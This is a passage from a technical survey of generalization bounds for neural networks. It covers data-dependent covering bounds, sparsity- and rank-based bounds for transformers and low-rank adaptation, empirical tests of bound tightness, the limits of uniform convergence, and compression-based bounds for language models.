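The bounds so far limit the size of the signal entering layer $i$ to $H\prod_{j<i}\|A_j\|_\sigma$. On real data the signal is often far smaller, and we can measure it. But we cannot put the measured value directly into the bound, because the proof needs a class of functions that we fix before seeing the data, and the class of all networks whose hidden signals are small on these training inputs depends on the data. A network in that class could also produce very large signals on new inputs, which the measurement does not cover.

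Wei and Ma (2020), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, solve this problem by changing the loss. In the version that Nong and Ledent use, each hidden layer has a limit $b$ on the length of its signal. The layer's penalty is 0 for lengths up to $b$, rises linearly to 1 at $2b$, and stays at 1 beyond that. The augmented loss is the maximum of the original loss and all the layers' penalties.

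The augmented loss is never below the original loss, so a bound on the expected augmented loss also bounds the original risk. If no training signal exceeds its limit, the two losses agree on the training set. We fix the possible limits in advance, so the class of augmented losses for each choice does not depend on the data. A union bound over these choices lets us pick one after training.

The new loss also makes the class easier to cover. We choose the radii so that an approximate signal differs from the true one by at most $b$.

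- If an approximate signal is longer than $3b$, the true signal is longer than $2b$. Both augmented losses are then 1, whatever the later layers do.
- If no approximate signal is longer than $3b$, we can use $3b$ in place of the product of norms when we cover the next layer.

The covers therefore no longer have to be proper, because the loss now deals with approximate signals that are too long.

In Nong and Ledent's final bound, the largest measured signal entering layer $i$ replaces $H\prod_{j<i}\|A_j\|_\sigma$, but the product over the layers above $i$ remains. The first layer's term does not change, because the signal entering that layer is the input. Suppose ten equally wide layers each have spectral norm 2 and the same quasi-norm at $p=1$, and that inputs and hidden signals have length 1. Augmentation then reduces the main term of the bound by about 55 percent, but the first layer's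 term still contains the factor $2^9$.

Wei and Ma replace the product above each layer as well, by adding penalties on the Jacobians between layers. This is harder, because such a penalty itself depends on the hidden signals and may change abruptly when they move. They therefore penalize the Jacobian between every pair of layers, and extend cover composition from a chain of layers to general computational graphs. Let $t$ be the largest length of any input or hidden signal and $\kappa$ the largest norm of any of these Jacobians, both measured on the training data and both at least 1. For a network that classifies all training examples with margin at least $\gamma$, the leading term of their simplified bound on the test error is of order

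$$\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac\kappa\gamma+L^3\kappa^2\Big)\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

up to logarithms. A second term contains the sums of absolute weights.

The bound grows polynomially with depth if $t$ and $\kappa$ stay bounded, but the powers are high. For $\kappa=1$ and ten layers, $L^3\kappa^2$ is 1,000, about the same as the product of ten spectral norms of 2. For fifty layers it is 125,000, while the product of fifty such norms is about $10^{15}$. Wei and Ma say the unusual powers of $\kappa$ come from simplifying their full theorem, which uses each Jacobian separately.

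The theorem requires smooth activations. A ReLU network's Jacobian jumps when a neuron switches on or off, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights can change the penalty. For ReLU networks, Wei and Ma sketch a bound that also depends on how far the neurons' inputs are from zero. They point out that some of these inputs are very close to zero in practice, which makes such a bound large.

### Counting active neurons

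A ReLU network can also have sparse activations, meaning that most neurons output zero on any given example. Muthukumar and Sulam use this sparsity to improve the PAC-Bayes bound, as Nong and Ledent describe. Let $k$ be the largest number of active neurons in any layer on any training example. The improved bound replaces $\sqrt W$ with $\sqrt k$, and it replaces the spectral norm of each weight matrix with the largest spectral norm of any submatrix that has at most $k$ rows and $k$ columns.

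The result needs a safety margin for the silent neurons, because a weight change that activates them would increase $k$. Muthukumar and Sulam therefore include a condition in the training loss that these neurons' inputs lie far enough below zero.

A network can have few active neurons on each example and still have many nonzero weights, because different neurons can be active on different examples. To compare the bounds, Nong and Ledent consider a layer with $h$ weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. They treat depth as constant and spectral norms as 1. The table gives the number of examples each bound requires, up to constants and logarithms, for $W=1{,}000$, $h=1{,}000$ and $k=50$.

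| Bound | Order of examples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | $h$ | 1,000 |
| Active neurons | $hk$ | 50,000 |
| Spectral bound and PAC-Bayes bound | $hW$ | 1,000,000 |
| All parameters | $W^2$ | 1,000,000 |

### A comparison on CIFAR-10

Nong and Ledent evaluated their bound on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The networks had three convolutional layers, with 64, 128 and 256 channels, followed by five fully connected layers. The fully connected layers had a width of 400, 600, 800 or 1,000. The training loss included an $\ell_p$ quasi-norm penalty with $p=0.5$ and a coefficient of 0.001.

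For these networks the bound counts each shared kernel weight once, but the width factors of hidden convolutional layers also include the spatial size of each layer's output. Nong and Ledent compared their bound with the parameter-counting bound of Graf and colleagues and with the low-rank bound from 2025. They computed their bound and the low-rank bound with and without augmentation, and chose the best $p$ for each layer by a line search.

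Both newer bounds were much smaller than the parameter-counting bound, and the sparse bound grew more slowly with the width of the layers. Augmentation shifted the best values of $p$ upward, as the threshold calculation predicts. When signals are shorter, covering the small weights by their norms takes fewer points, so moving more weights into that part lowers the bound.

The penalty used during training pushed the weights towards sparsity, which gives the sparse bounds an advantage in the comparison. The calculations omit logarithmic factors or replace them with $\sqrt L$, so they are more reliable for comparing growth rates than values.

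### Trained transformers

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (May 2026) applies the split by singular values to the query–key, value and feedforward matrices of a transformer. After training, we can choose a separate $p$ between 0 and 2 for each matrix in each layer. Like the bound of Edelman and colleagues, the resulting bound contains the logarithm of the sequence length.

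The next table compares the factor multiplying $1/\sqrt n$ with that of Edelman and colleagues, for $L$ layers of width $W$ whose matrices have bounded spectral norm. It omits constants and logarithms. $C$ is the factor by which one layer can enlarge an error.

| Further limit on each matrix | Spectrum-adaptive bound | Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at most $r$ ($p=0$) | $\sqrt{rLW}$ | $C^LL^{3/2}\sqrt{rW}$ |
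| Frobenius norm at most $f$ ($p=2$) | $\sqrt f\,C^{L/2}L\,W^{3/4}$ | $f\,C^LL^{3/2}\sqrt W$ |
| None ($p=0$, rank at most $W$) | $\sqrt L\,W$ | $C^LL^{3/2}W$ |

At $p=0$ the factor $C^L$ disappears because the covers depend on error growth only through a logarithm. Even with $C=1$, the new bound for rank $r$ is smaller by a factor of $L$. The factor $\sqrt W$ in that bound is the dependence on dimension that was missing from the rank-based theorem of Li and colleagues. The last column uses general inequalities between norms, which can be loose for a particular trained matrix.

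The paper tests these growth rates on BERT Miniatures, a published set of small language models of various depths and widths. These models have several attention heads and other components that the theorem leaves out, so the paper adapts the leading factors of the two bounds to their architecture. The new bound's factor grew more slowly than the other's with both depth and width.

The best choice was $p=0$ for every matrix, layer and attention head, so the test gives no evidence that intermediate values help on real models. The matrices within each head have rank at most 64 by design, which favours a bound based on rank. The singular values of the feedforward matrices fall off more slowly, but a positive $p$ still increased the bound for them more than it reduced it, with the increase including a power of $C^L$. The transformer bound does not use measured activations, which favoured larger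 values of $p$ on CIFAR-10.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation makes low rank part of the design. It adapts a pretrained model to a new task by freezing a $d\times d$ weight matrix $A_0$ and training only a correction $BC$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $C$ has $r$ rows. With $d=4{,}096$ and $r=8$, the correction has 65,536 weights, while the full matrix has 16.8 million.

Arunan J (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation*, bounds the excess risk of the correction with the smallest training loss. The $d\times d$ matrices of rank at most $r$ and bounded Frobenius norm have an entropy of order $rd\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which by itself gives a rate of $\sqrt{rd/n}$, up to logarithms. Two further assumptions allow localization to improve the rate. The best correction has some rank $r^*\le r$, and the risk grows quadratically with the distance from it. The excess risk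 is then at most of order

$$\frac{rd\ln n}{n}.$$

The proof assumes that the class contains the line segment from the best correction to any other correction, but a point on that segment can have rank up to $r+r^*$. One can fix this by covering matrices of rank $2r$ instead, which roughly doubles the entropy.

The lower bound uses a packing of at least $e^{c\,rd}$ well-separated matrices of rank $r$, for some constant $c>0$. Suppose one of them generated the data through noisy linear measurements. We scale the packing so that the squared distances between its members are a small multiple of $rd/n$. Each example then gives information of order $rd/n$ about which matrix is the true one, and $n$ examples give less than the $c\,rd$ needed to identify it. By Fano's inequality, every estimator often picks a wrong matrix, so its expected error is at least of order $rd/n$.

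The two bounds match up to $\ln n$ when $r=r^*$. As printed, the lower bound is $rd/n$ for every $r\ge r^*$. This cannot hold for $r$ much larger than $r^*$, because the same paper describes an estimator that achieves $r^*d/n$, up to logarithms, for all such $r$. The estimator penalizes the sum of the singular values and then truncates the result to rank $r$.

Arunan J concludes that without such a penalty, the best rank is exactly $r^*$. A smaller rank leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and a larger one fits more noise. In a simulation with $d=64$, $r^*=4$ and 2,000 examples, the excess risk without the penalty was 0.33 at rank 4 and 1.83 at rank 32. With the penalty, it was 0.27 at both ranks. The unpenalized method was a truncated one-step estimate, not an exact minimizer of the training loss.

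Arunan J also fine-tuned two language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on 500 examples per run. The experiments covered eight ranks from 1 to 128, with seven random seeds for each.

| Model and task | Rank with lowest loss | Loss at that rank | Loss at rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 8 | 0.385 | 0.519 |
| DistilBERT, paraphrases | 32 | 0.574 | 0.637 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 32 | 0.271 | 0.642 |

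The increase at rank 128 was statistically significant for the two sentiment tasks but not for paraphrases. All ranks used the same learning rate, so unstable training could also explain the increase. RoBERTa's accuracy at rank 128 fell from 90 to 65 percent, and its results varied about seven times as much between seeds as at rank 32.

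## What the bounds say about trained networks

To estimate how often a trained network errs, we only need to test it on new examples. With 10,000 of them, the true error rate is within 0.014 of the measured one with 95 percent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. A generalization bound is meant instead to explain, from the training data and the weights, why the error is low. We can judge a bound by whether its value is below 1, whether it ranks networks in the order of their generalization gaps, and whether it falls as the training set grows.

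Most of the experiments on these questions date from 2017 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards. The newer results for language models come from a different method, which describes one compressed network instead of covering a function class.

### Values far above 1

In 2022 Graf and colleagues computed twelve bounds on the Rademacher complexity of two convolutional ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. The 6-layer network classified 72.5 percent of the test images correctly, and the 11-layer network 77.9 percent. Every bound exceeded 1, although the Rademacher complexity of losses between 0 and 1 never does. They substituted the measured norms into the formulas without the union bound this requires, so valid bounds would be even larger.

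The smallest values came from bounds that depend mainly on the number of parameters. Even these cannot be small here. The 6-layer network has about 2.37 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Setting the logarithmic factor in Graf and colleagues' own parameter-based bound to 1 leaves

$$12\sqrt{\frac{2\times2.37\times10^6}{50{,}000}}\approx117 .$$

The norm-based covering bounds were larger. Most of the peeling bounds grew faster with depth because the products of the norms they use grew faster than the product of spectral norms.

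### True labels and random labels

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random labels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a step size of 0.01, without weight decay, batch normalization or any other regularization. The network can fit both sets of labels, but training on random labels doesn't help it classify new images. A good complexity measure should therefore be larger for the network trained on random labels.

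The product of the spectral norms was larger for random labels and closely tracked the generalization gap during training, while the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

Bartlett and colleagues also divided each training example's margin by $R_A\|X\|_F/n$, the complexity factor in their margin theorem. The margins for true and random labels had similar distributions before this normalization, but afterwards the margins for true labels were clearly larger. The normalized distributions also stabilized during training, even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay did not visibly change these distributions.

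Normalized margins ranked the data sets by difficulty mostly sensibly. MNIST had much larger margins than CIFAR-10, and when both had random labels, MNIST's were slightly smaller. However, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although networks trained on CIFAR-100 do far better than chance.

### Accuracy under tighter norm limits

Graf and colleagues tested whether a network needs norms as large as ordinary training produces. They trained a ResNet18 residual network and, after every 15 steps, moved its weights back inside limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant and (2,1) distance from initialization. They removed batch normalization to meet the assumptions of their theorem, and removing it raised the test error.

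The table compares ordinary training with the tightest limits that did not increase the test error. The Lipschitz constants are medians over the layers, and the last two columns give bounds on the Rademacher complexity.

| Data set and training | Lipschitz constant | Test error | Generalization gap | Norm-based bound | Parameter-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.63 | 0.24 | 0.24 | $1.0\times10^{10}$ | 880 |
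| CIFAR-10, limited | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.15 | $1.8\times10^{8}$ | 780 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 2.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 | $1.7\times10^{11}$ | 930 |
| CIFAR-100, limited | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.16 | $2.6\times10^{8}$ | 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 3.05 | 0.62 | 0.62 | $4.5\times10^{13}$ | 1,100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, limited | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.21 | $8.9\times10^{8}$ | 890 |

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the limits reduced the norm-based bound by a factor of about 50,000 without raising the test error. Graf and colleagues call this unneeded capacity "excess capacity". The parameter-based bound fell by only 19 percent, because it depends on the norms through a logarithm.

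The norm-based bound ranks all six networks in the order of their gaps, while the parameter-based bound gets one pair wrong. But the norm-based bound greatly exaggerates the differences, growing 250,000-fold from the smallest gap to the largest while the gap itself grows about fourfold. The limited networks have smaller gaps but no longer fit their training data. On Tiny ImageNet their training error was 41 percent. Graf and colleagues used the test data to choose the limits, so the experiment shows that such networks exist but does not estimate their error on fresh data.

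### Rankings across thousands of networks

These experiments changed the data or the norm limits but kept the architecture fixed. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) instead varied the architecture and the training method. They warn that training on random labels can give misleading results because it changes the data artificially.

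Their main analysis used 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. Repeated runs and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They trained the networks to about the same loss and compared more than 40 complexity measures with the generalization gap. The rank correlation they used is 1 if a measure orders every pair of networks correctly and $-1$ if it orders every pair incorrectly.

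| Measure | All networks | Only depth varies | Only width varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | −0.26 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

A correlation of $-0.54$ means that the spectral bound ordered only about 23 percent of pairs correctly, far worse than guessing. Much of the failure came from depth, because the bound grew with depth while deeper networks had smaller gaps in this study. Using zero instead of the initial weights as the reference improved the correlation but left it negative. The spectral bound still carried more information about the gap than the other norm-based measures did, although it tended to be larger when the gap was smaller.

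Sharpness did best. It measures how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error exceeds 10 percent. Like the perturbation lemmas, it concerns the effect of changing the weights, but it measures it on the trained network instead of bounding it by a product of norms.

An average correlation can hide consistent failures in particular cases. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore looked for the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They trained networks with ten random seeds per setting and compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as depth 2 and depth 3. They evaluated 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number images.

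For every measure, Dziugaite and colleagues found at least one pair of settings that it ordered wrongly for all seeds. Depth's effect was hard to predict with any of the measures, although some based on PAC-Bayes bounds worked for particular changes of depth. Width was difficult to test because it barely affected the generalization gap. After they removed differences that could be noise, only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained. Spectral measures again did poorly on average, while path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures did better.

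### Bounds that grow with the training set

The spectral bound contains a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, but the norms in it can also depend on $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured this dependence for five-layer ReLU networks of width 1,024 trained on MNIST. They used SGD with one example per step and stopped when the network classified 99 percent of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10.

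As the training set size $n$ grew, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. The Euclidean distance of the weights from initialization grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, so both the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of 3.3 but makes the bounds at least 6.6 times larger.

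A better choice of reference matrices would not solve the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained pairs of networks from the same initialization on independent training sets, and the distance between their weights grew with $n$ too, so no fixed reference can stay close to both networks. Evaluating the bounds at larger margins did not help either.

The growth depends on the training method, and the bounds behaved better when SGD used larger batches. In Dziugaite and colleagues' study, most measures correctly predicted the effect of more data. The exceptions included the product of Frobenius norms, which sometimes rose with $n$ in small, shallow networks. Parameter-counting bounds largely avoid the problem because they barely depend on the norms.

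### A case where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of norm could fix this kind of bound. They constructed a linear classification problem in which no uniform bound on the absolute gap works, even one that covers only the classifiers that training produces.

1. Each label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has a signal part $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a noise part $z$ of $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $32/D$.
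2. The classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. Its weights are then $2nu$ on the signal and $\sum_iy_iz_i$ on the noise.
3. On a new input, the signal adds $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to the score of the correct label. The noise adds a random term with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 for $D=1{,}000\,n$. The classifier then errs on only about 4 in 100,000 new inputs.
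4. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 to the correct side, because the weights contain that example's own noise.
5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example. The score becomes about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

The noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of data sets, but it must hold for every remaining data set and every classifier trained on one of them. If $\delta\le1/4$, then with probability at least one half, both a random data set and its reversed version remain. The classifier trained on the original has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the reversed set, so the uniform bound must be nearly 1.

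They found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD on large networks generally finds a simple decision boundary with small irregularities around the training data. Their proof applies to bounds on the absolute gap, and they extend it to PAC-Bayes bounds. The proof does not rule out a purely one-sided bound, or uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

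The result is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability in the theorem requires success on every data distribution, whereas the example concerns one algorithm on particular distributions.

### Uniform convergence for a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the trained predictor may not belong to any class with a small uniform bound. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate $g$ that resembles the trained predictor $f$ and does belong to such a class:

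$$\mathbb E[R(f)-\hat R(f)]=\mathbb E[R(f)-R(g)]+\mathbb E[R(g)-\hat R(g)]+\mathbb E[\hat R(g)-\hat R(f)].$$

Uniform convergence bounds the middle term, and other arguments must bound the other two. In the linear example, we can obtain the surrogate $g$ by setting the noise weights to zero. It has few parameters and makes no errors, and the calculation in the third step shows that $f$ errs on very few new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter also mention $g$, but object that a bound for $g$ does not explain why $f$ generalizes. The dispute is thus mainly about how much of the explanation must come from uniform convergence.

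Negrea and colleagues compare the method to a single cover, but with this method the error from replacing $f$ with its surrogate need not vanish. Each problem needs its own argument to bound that error.

Their main example is linear regression with more weights than examples, where the predictor fits noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is the predictor that the same method would learn from noiseless labels. After they corrected an error in the first version of the paper, their result needs the same conditions as an earlier analysis and gives essentially the same bound on the expected risk. The example shows that uniform convergence can contribute to a proof even when it fails for the trained predictor, but it does not provide a surrogate for a deep network trained on real data.

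### Encoding one trained network

A compressed copy of a trained network is a surrogate that we can compute. Suppose we fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let $\ell(f)$ be the number of bits that describe $f$. The numbers $2^{-\ell(f)}$ then add up to at most 1. We can allow each function a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-\ell(f)}$ in Hoeffding's inequality, and the union bound gives

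$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ell(f)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every encodable $f$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and losses in an interval of length $C$. With one million bits, ten million examples and $C=1$, the square root is about 0.19.

This is the finite-class bound with unequal weights. A cover gives every function in the class the same penalty, but here a network with a short description gets a small penalty, however many others the code can describe. The description length depends on which network training found. If we also use the data to choose the code, we have to include the bits that specify that choice. For example, picking one of 1,024 rounding scales after training adds ten bits. Alternatively, we can choose the code or prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

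The guarantee applies to the compressed network, not the original. Rounding or pruning changes the function, and bounding that change with a perturbation lemma would reintroduce the product of norms into the bound.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces how the method developed. In 2018 Arora and colleagues measured how well a network's layers withstand perturbations and used this to bound the error of a compressed version. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues worked directly with code length. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues restricted training to a small subspace and quantized the result, and in 2024 they extended the approach to language models and real-valued losses.

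Similar bounds for language models replace $n$ with the number of training tokens. With 2 billion tokens and 4 bits per weight, the square root above is about 0.26 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.83 for one with a billion. At a fixed number of bits per weight, the bound therefore gets worse as the model grows, even if the larger model predicts better.

*Requential Coding* (July 2026) obtains much shorter descriptions by using self-generated training data to compress a distilled model. For models of various sizes trained for one epoch on 2 billion tokens, its bound improved with model size, as did the true test loss. Quantization bounds were competitive only for small models trained on unusually many tokens, even under the idealized assumption that 4-bit rounding causes no loss. The requential bound applies to the distilled model, but the test loss comes from models trained in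 the ordinary way.

Fine-tuning can also shorten the code. If the pretrained weights are fixed before we draw the fine-tuning examples, we only have to encode the correction. In the earlier example, a rank-8 correction to a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix takes about 262,000 bits at 4 bits per weight, compared with 67 million for the full matrix. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) builds compression certificates from quantized fine-tuning adaptors for models that act as judges.

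Some bounds apply to the original model but include an extra term. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a language model's risk through a simplified surrogate and adds an estimate of the loss that the simplification causes. Estimating that loss with Hoeffding's inequality for a single function requires examples that were not used to choose either model.

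Covering bounds for whole classes are still too loose to be useful on large networks. In November 2026 Nong and Ledent wrote that their own bounds, which were much smaller than parameter-counting bounds in their CIFAR-10 comparison, "remain vacuous at realistic scale for large and deep architectures". They say the same of all uniform-convergence bounds that do not use data-dependent priors. Their bounds apply to the trained network, including its small weights, whereas discretization treats those weights as a perturbation to remove.
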